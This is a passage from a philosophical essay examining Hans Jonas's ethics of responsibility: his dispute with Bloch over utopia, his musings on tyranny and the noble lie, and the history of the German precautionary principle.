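Jonas fears that people who believe in utopia will sacrifice the present to it. Nielsen-Sikora quotes his warning that for such believers "even the most extreme" might become a serious option. Jonas thinks Marxists made this danger worse by planning to bring about utopia through a dictatorship, which is itself a temptation to extreme measures. He adds that he does not need to list history's atrocities.

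Jonas reasons that if a perfect society would benefit all later generations, almost any sacrifice by one generation looks small beside it. But his own ethics has a similar weakness. He treats the end of humanity as an infinite loss, so a ruler convinced that it was near could justify almost anything to prevent it. In both cases the danger is greatest when people are certain that the perfect society or the disaster will come.

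Bloch's best defence is his lecture on whether hope can be disappointed, which distinguishes hope from confidence. Someone who knows that the classless society may never arrive has much less reason to kill for it. Bloch's distinction between abstract and concrete utopia should also help. Gerlach cites his remark that earlier utopians gave nine-tenths of their space to the future state, while Marx gave more than nine-tenths to criticism of the present. Marx left no detailed plan that people could be forced to follow.

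The lack of a blueprint also means that nobody can check whether a sacrifice has brought the goal any closer, so those in power can always ask for another. Bloch's support for the Moscow trials shows that his philosophy did not keep him from accepting such sacrifices. The principle in his lecture is good, but he stated it more than twenty years after the trials.

Valverde complains that Jonas confuses Marxism with the communist regimes, and asks where a real Marxist regime ever existed. He cites the philosopher István Mészáros, who held that the Soviet Union never became truly socialist. Marx's ideas are not the same as Soviet policy. But if no failed regime counts as a real attempt at Marxism, no experience could count against the theory, and this excuse is incompatible with a hope that is supposed to learn from disappointment.

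The Cold War, which Nielsen-Sikora counts among Jonas's motives, helps explain why he tied utopia so closely to dictatorship. His argument still deserves consideration, because people have used other promises of a perfect society to excuse violence, and soil erosion has continued since the Cold War ended.

The connection with dictatorship is nevertheless looser than Jonas suggests. Suárez Muller points to Martin Buber's *Paths in Utopia*, a defence of the early socialists whom Marx had dismissed as dreamers. Buber wanted people to change society from below by voluntarily forming cooperatives. If a cooperative fails, its members can leave. Jonas's objection applies to people who have both a final goal and the power to impose it, and Buber would have given nobody that power.

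Suárez Muller goes too far when he says that only utopian desire can protect us from totalitarianism. Courts and contested elections also protect people, whether or not anyone dreams of a better society.

### Preservation or emancipation

Suárez Muller also criticizes Jonas's own position, objecting that he rejects both capitalism and communism as dead ends without offering a third way. Jonas asks politicians and citizens to be responsible, but hardly describes the institutions in which they could be. Suárez Muller therefore thinks that responsibility for the future requires a picture of a society worth aiming for. The objection has some merit. A country that wants to leave its descendants fertile soil has to decide how its farmers will make a living, and it can't do that with warnings alone. It needs a workable plan, but it can make one without any idea of a perfect society.

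The German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel (1922–2017) asked in the title of an essay whether responsibility now means only preservation and self-restraint, or still also the liberation and realisation of humanity. He had already discussed Jonas's book in a radio course on ethics in 1980–81, as Böhler (2017) recalls in *Was gilt?*. Apel's discourse ethics holds that a way of acting is right only if everyone who could take part in a free argument would agree to it under ideal conditions.

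Apel thought it meant both. In an essay developed from a 1967 lecture in Gothenburg, he had already set two aims for all human action. People must secure the survival of humanity, the actual community of those who argue with one another, and they must bring it closer to an ideal community in which everyone has an equal say. He held that humanity must survive in order to progress towards equality, and that this progress gives survival its purpose.

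This exposes a gap in Jonas's imperative. Suppose that rich countries could protect the conditions for life on earth by keeping poor countries poor. Humanity would continue, and many people would be free and capable of moral judgement, so the imperative alone might not forbid the arrangement. Jonas would surely have condemned it, but he would have to appeal to other duties he accepts, namely the ordinary duties of justice and a duty to the hungry. In Apel's view, the poor would have an objection that nobody could answer in a fair argument.

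Apel's approach has its own weakness. Apel refused, at a discussion with Jonas in Kiel, to say where ethics should limit genetic engineering, saying that discourse ethics has only the formal rule of settling every conflict by argument. People who will be born in two hundred years cannot join the argument, and those who speak for them need some idea of what to protect. Jonas tries to provide one, but according to Böhler he admitted that his theory of value was a metaphysical belief that could justify no more than "an option".

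### What Jonas says about hope

Jonas returns to hope at the end of his book, where he explains that he sets a principle of responsibility, not of fear, against Bloch's principle of hope. He says that both hope and fear belong to responsibility. Nobody acts without hoping to achieve something, and the fear he has in mind should move people to act, not stop them. Bloch wrote that "reason cannot flourish without hope, hope cannot speak without reason".

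Gerlach therefore doubts that the two principles exclude each other. Bloch had called Hobbes's political theory, which is based on fear, the strictest cousin of utopia, and Gerlach suggests that responsibility may likewise be a stricter cousin of hope. He concludes that blind hope without responsibility is dangerous and that responsibility without hope makes people wretched. This is true, but it makes reconciling the two principles sound too easy. A government that must choose between pursuing a project to end poverty and avoiding a small risk of irreversible damage still has to know which should take priority.

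The titles *The Principle of Hope* and *The Imperative of Responsibility* overstate the disagreement by suggesting a choice between hope and responsibility. Jonas did not object to hoping for a better life, but he denied that people may pursue it by risking the conditions for any human life. Bloch never worked out how people should act on hope when doing so carries such a risk.

In a late interview quoted by Nielsen-Sikora, Jonas even said that he had "a certain hope" in education through catastrophes, which might still have a healing effect in time. Bloch could have agreed, since he too expected people to learn from disappointment. But Jonas was hoping for disasters small enough that people could still act on what they had learned.

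## From the book to politics and the precautionary principle

### Who read the book

Jonas became famous late in life, and mainly in Germany, which he had fled. *The Imperative of Responsibility* sold 200,000 copies, unusually many for such a dense book, according to Suhrkamp's notice for his *Memoirs / Erinnerungen*. In the United States, where he lived, scholars of European philosophy admired him, but few other people knew his name.

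When asked what he would read on holiday at the Brahmsee, a lake in northern Germany, the Social Democratic chancellor Helmut Schmidt named Jonas's book, "of course". An interviewer recalls the remark in Jonas's *Das Prinzip Verantwortung in der technisch-industriellen Welt* (1990) and thinks it did a lot to make the book known. The remark is not evidence that Jonas changed Schmidt's policies. Schmidt went on supporting nuclear power, while the environmental movement that opposed his reactors made the book a standard work.

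When Jonas received the Peace Prize of the German Book Trade in 1987, the conservative Catholic philosopher Robert Spaemann gave the speech in his honour. Spaemann (1987) praised Jonas for exposing the utopian belief in endless growth, which Spaemann thought had begun to collapse with the first oil crisis. He also used Jonas's example of the newborn infant to argue against abortion, which Jonas had not done.

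Theis remarks that the environmental movement read Jonas selectively. Jonas's acceptance speech offered little support to anyone who hoped to leave industrial society behind. He said that giving up technology was not an option, because even repairing the damage would take new inventions, which would bring new risks. He thought it would be obscene to preach conservation to the hungry, and that the duty to cut back fell first on rich countries, which had built the technology and consumed most of what it produced.

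The German Greens still claim Jonas. As Dries (2023) notes in *Primadonnendämmerung*, Suhrkamp published a new edition of the book in 2020, the year of the party's fortieth anniversary, with a cover in the style of its early posters and an afterword by Robert Habeck, one of its leaders. Early in 2023 the climate activist Luisa Neubauer held up the paperback for the cameras at Lützerath, a village that police were clearing for a lignite mine, as Nielsen-Sikora recounts in *Mehr als nur ein Philosoph der Verantwortung*. Habeck, by then economics minister, had negotiated the deal that gave up the village in return for ending coal power in the region by 2030 instead of 2038. Both could appeal to Jonas, since both wanted to protect the climate for later generations, but his imperative of responsibility did not settle whether they should accept the compromise.

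### Tyranny and the noble lie

The most controversial pages of the book are about who could make people consume less. Jonas assumed that humanity was heading for catastrophe if nothing changed. In a democracy, a majority would have to vote for sacrifices that would benefit people not yet born. A communist government could impose those sacrifices without a vote, and its citizens were already used to going without for a common cause. Jonas therefore saw advantages in a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights", and thought a communist one would be better at reducing consumption than the capitalist democracies.

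He then considers whether such a government should lie. In Plato's *Republic*, the rulers tell citizens that a god mixed gold, silver or baser metals into their souls, so that everyone will accept their place. Jonas imagines rulers who keep promising a Marxist utopia that they know will never come, because people might bear permanent austerity more easily if they believed it was a stage on the way to abundance. This would put "the principle of fear under the mask of the principle of hope", and Bloch's hope would serve only as propaganda. Jonas does not rule this out, but he adds that the grim truth might also inspire people, and he calls that the better hope.

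Richard Wolin, an American intellectual historian, made the best-known charge of eco-authoritarianism against Jonas. He traces these passages to Plato's belief that a wise few should rule the rest. He also objects to Jonas's comparison of the statesman with a parent because it treats citizens as children. He thinks Jonas entertained the idea seriously, because in a late interview with *Der Spiegel* Jonas again imagined a dictatorship by humanity's saviours and doubted that democracy in its present form was suited to the task.

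Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, replies that the passages themselves apply the heuristics of fear. Jonas describes a tyranny so that readers will recoil from it and change their habits while they can still choose. Dinneen points to Jonas's remark that the solution must come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary". On this reading, Jonas uses tyranny much as he uses *Brave New World*, as a warning about what people could lose.

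Jonas gave almost the same explanation himself in 1987. He complained that readers had taken his warning about the "spectre of tyranny" for a recommendation. He had meant that an extreme emergency leaves no time for the slow procedures of democracy, so people must not let things go that far. There is also a practical reason to believe him about the lie, because publishing a plan to deceive citizens would make the deception less likely to work.

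Still, Dinneen's reading does not fit everything Jonas wrote. Jonas discusses how well tyranny would work, whereas someone who wanted to frighten people away from it would dwell on what it does to them. The *Spiegel* interview also came after his clarification. He seems to have feared dictatorship and hoped to avoid it, but to have believed that it could save humanity if everything else failed.

That belief was the real mistake, because tyrants rarely have the knowledge it assumes they have. Dinneen wonders whether any tyranny has ever been both well-intentioned and well-informed. Kerry Whiteside, a political scientist whom Dinneen discusses, objected that Jonas compares real democracies with an idealised communism. Dinneen answers that Jonas also looks at actual communist states and their difficulties, but these did not make him give up the idea.

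The two German states offered a good test. East Germany burned lignite with hardly any filters, and in 1982 its government made environmental data a state secret. In West Germany the press reported that the forests were dying, voters became alarmed, and in 1983 the government ordered large power stations to remove most of the sulphur from their smoke. They had largely done so by the end of the decade. The East German government had all the power Jonas could have wanted, but no one could publish the bad news or vote the government out for ignoring it.

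Jonas's suggestions in 1987 were more democratic. He wanted independent experts from many fields to keep informing the public until even reluctant politicians gave way. He also passed on an idea from people who knew constitutional law, a field in which he admitted he was no expert. A constitution could require parliament, rather than the market, to decide on risky new technologies with possibly irreversible effects. Each would need a special decision, made after a long moratorium and by more than a simple majority. For such technologies, anything parliament had not expressly allowed would be forbidden.

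This proposal is much better than the noble lie. Constitutions already stop majorities from abolishing basic rights, and Jonas wanted a similar protection for people who cannot vote yet. But he conceded that this protection would apply only to new technologies. To deal with the damage already under way, people in rich countries would have to consume less. He did not know how they could do so without causing mass unemployment, and he left that problem to the economists.

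Later events have supported his warning that delay endangers freedom. In 2021, ruling on a complaint by Neubauer and others, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found that the country's climate law allowed so many emissions before 2030 that later governments might have to restrict people's freedom drastically. The judges relied on basic rights and on a 1994 constitutional article that commits the state to protect the natural foundations of life "in responsibility for future generations". The wording resembles Jonas's, although lawyers had been debating such an article since the 1970s. Parliament tightened the law within months by ordinary democratic means.

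### Whether Jonas founded the precautionary principle

Dinneen calls it "generally accepted" that Jonas laid the theoretical foundation for the precautionary principle, though he notes that Jonas never mentions the principle by name. This is wrong as a claim about where the principle came from, because West German officials and lawmakers had developed it before Jonas's book appeared. They called it the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, from a word that means both precaution and provision for the future.

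The idea was already in the Atomic Energy Act of 1959, which obliged reactor operators to take the precautions against damage that science and technology required. In 1971 the federal government made long-term planning an aim of its first environmental programme. Parliament wrote precaution into the Federal Immission Control Act, a law on air pollution and noise, in 1974. Factory owners now had to limit emissions as far as the best current technology allowed, even if nobody had shown that their factory was harming anyone. In a 1976 report, the government explained precaution as a general principle of its environmental policy.

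These drafters could not have drawn on Jonas's book, which was not published until 1979. He gave his Los Angeles lecture in 1972, but that was after the environmental programme, and nothing suggests that the officials in Bonn knew of it.

German judges considered a question close to Jonas's before he published his book. In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on whether the law permitted a fast breeder reactor, which produces plutonium as it runs, at Kalkar on the lower Rhine. The judges held that if lawmakers had to rule out every danger with absolute certainty, the state could license hardly any technology, so citizens must live with the risk that remains after all reasonable precautions. Jonas would have accepted this for ordinary accidents but not for a danger to humanity as a whole, a distinction the court did not make.

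The principle spread through diplomacy. In 1987 ministers from the North Sea countries agreed that they might have to control the most dangerous substances before science had clearly proved them harmful. Five years later, governments at the Earth Summit adopted a broader version as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. In a communication of February 2000, the European Commission explained how it would apply the principle in the European Union. Neither the Rio Declaration nor the communication mentions Jonas, and both differ from his rule, the priority of the bad prognosis, on every important point.

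| | Jonas's rule | Rio Declaration, Principle 15 | European Commission, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A danger to the existence of humanity or to genuine human life | A threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment | A possible danger to the environment or to human, animal or plant health |
| How much evidence it needs | A serious, well-founded possibility | Less than full scientific certainty | A scientific evaluation that identifies a danger but cannot determine the risk |
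| Whether costs count | No, when humanity is at stake | Yes, measures must be cost-effective | Yes, though health comes before economic interests |
| Who must prove the case | In effect, whoever wants to take the risk | Left open | The producer if the product needs approval in advance; otherwise it depends on the case |

In 2013, for example, the European Commission restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides after the EU's food safety agency had found risks to honeybees and large gaps in the data. It planned to review the decision as new studies came in, and in 2018 it banned almost all outdoor use. This was typical precaution, because the danger was serious but limited and officials could revise their decision. Jonas's rule would not have applied, because the loss of some bees does not threaten the existence of humanity. Where his rule does apply, it is far stricter than the Commission's,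 since no economic benefit could justify the risk.

Under Principle 15, governments may not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for postponing action. But the principle does not oblige them to act on every bad forecast, and it sets a lower standard for countries with fewer means. Jonas made a similar allowance for the poor, but if humanity itself was in danger, he would have rejected the principle's condition that protection must be cost-effective.

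The two traditions come closest on the burden of proof. Spaemann demanded in his speech that anyone whose project threatens large and irreversible damage prove it harmless, and Jonas's constitutional proposal would have had much the same effect. The nearest official text is the non-binding World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1982. Under the charter, activities should not go ahead until people fully understand their possible harm to nature. This resembles Jonas's position, but the idea of a charter goes back to a proposal that President Mobutu of Zaire made in 1975.

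Such resemblances have encouraged large claims. A publisher's synopsis on the bookseller Blackwell's website credits Jonas with the idea of sustainable development, which a UN commission made famous in 1987. The synopsis also names the Social Democrat Volker Hauff, a member of that commission, among the politicians who had adopted Jonas's ethics, so he could have brought Jonas into the discussion. But conservation organisations had already made sustainable development the aim of a world strategy in 1980. The commission also wanted development to meet the needs of people living now, above all the poor, and this part of the idea is closer to Bloch.

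Jonas's influence on public debate is therefore well documented, unlike his influence on the precautionary principle. He gave people who already supported precaution a philosophical reason for it, and his fame in Germany may have made the principle more popular. That would be an achievement, but it would not make him the principle's founder.

### What happens when a warning works

Jonas knew that people would mock the prophets of doom if the disaster did not happen. He thought this unjust, because a warning is meant to prevent what it predicts, and he wrote of the prophets that "to have been wrong may be their merit".

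Hans Blumenberg (1920–1996), a German philosopher who had admired Jonas and gave a lecture course on his work in 1976, found this too convenient. In notes that Dries discusses, he complains that prophets of doom come out well whatever happens. If the disaster comes, people should have listened to them, and if it doesn't, they can take credit for preventing it, although no one can check whether they did. Blumenberg also thought that every alarm uses up some of the public's trust, leaving less for when it is needed. He therefore wanted an ethics that protects the value of serious warnings.

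The dying forests are a good example. Jonas said in 1987 that they and Chernobyl had done more to open people's eyes than all the preaching about the distant future. In the early 1980s some scientists had expected large forests to die within a few years, but the forests survived. The new filters reduced the acid in the rain, though scientists still disagree about how much danger the forests had been in. The warning led to cleaner air, which was worth having in any case, but it also gave later sceptics a favourite story about hysterical environmentalists.

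Blumenberg's objection raises a problem that Jonas overlooked, though it does not refute the priority of the bad prognosis. If false alarms make people ignore true ones, someone who cares about humanity's survival has a reason not to raise the alarm too readily. Jonas lessened this problem by restricting his rule to serious dangers. But the heuristics of fear encourages people to imagine disasters, and newspapers can easily report an imagined disaster as a forecast.

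Blumenberg also doubted that restraint would work. He quotes the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who held that giving up risky research has never prevented it, and adds that someone will then do it in a desert. He feared that blocking technical progress could itself cause a catastrophe in which people fight one another for what is left. Sunstein later made a similar point about regulation. Blumenberg also insisted that people alive now have a claim to survive too, so consideration for the future cannot be their only principle. Dries replies that warnings about climate change rest on overwhelming scientific evidence, not prophecy, and that Blumenberg's praise of progress sounds less convincing in a country where shoppers can choose between thirty refrigerators. This answers Blumenberg's suspicion of prophets where the climate is concerned, but many people alive now still have no refrigerator,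 so it does not answer his point about their claims.

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy took up Jonas's problem in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* ("For an Enlightened Doomsaying", 2002). He thinks that people often know a disaster is coming and still do not believe it, and that supporters of the precautionary principle are wrong to blame the failure to act on uncertainty. He recalls that before 1914, war with Germany seemed to Henri Bergson both probable and impossible, but as soon as it broke out it seemed normal.

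Dupuy blames the usual picture of time, in which the future branches into many possibilities. A disaster is then only one branch, and people can always hope to end up on a different one. He proposes that they treat the future as fixed, with the disaster already in it, and work out from there what to do now. But if they succeed in preventing the disaster, it was never part of the future, and the belief that led them to act was false.

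Dupuy takes his solution from nuclear deterrence. Two nuclear powers may keep the peace without either intending to attack, because both know that an accident or a loss of control could destroy them at any time. People continue to see the disaster as something they are postponing, and even a very small chance of it is enough to keep them careful. Dupuy wants to think about other catastrophes in the same way. The image of the future must be credible and terrible enough to make people act, but it must also allow that the disaster may not happen.

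Dupuy changes Jonas's rule considerably. Jonas asks decision-makers only to act as if a possible disaster were certain. Dupuy doubts that pretending would move anyone, so he wants them to believe that the disaster awaits them. He also has an answer to Blumenberg, because on his view a disaster that has not happened yet does not show that the warning was empty.

Dupuy's method is most convincing for nuclear war, where everyone agrees what the disaster would be and the weapons to cause it exist. It is less helpful when people must choose between several dangers, since he gives no rule for deciding which disaster to regard as fixed. It also carries a psychological risk, because some people who believe that a catastrophe is their destiny will conclude that there is no point in trying to put it off, though others will try. Jonas worried about this reaction, and warned in 1987 that panic must never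 make people forget that technology is the work of human freedom.

Social theorists writing about responsibility in the Anthropocene, the age in which human activity alters the whole planet, now tend to be wary of the apocalyptic side of Jonas. They are drawn to his idea that responsibility begins with something vulnerable that needs care. The usual question of who is to blame easily turns a political problem into a private one. A family can calculate its carbon footprint and feel guilty about it, for example, while a nearby power station keeps burning coal. Some of these theorists prefer to describe responsibility as a continuing response to a world in which animals, rivers and soils count as well as human beings.

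This corrects a weakness in how people talk about climate change, though Jonas never put the main burden on individuals. But a response requires a present demand. People today can face such a demand in a flooded valley, but not from those who will live there in three hundred years. Jonas introduced the heuristics of fear precisely because nobody hears from these future people.
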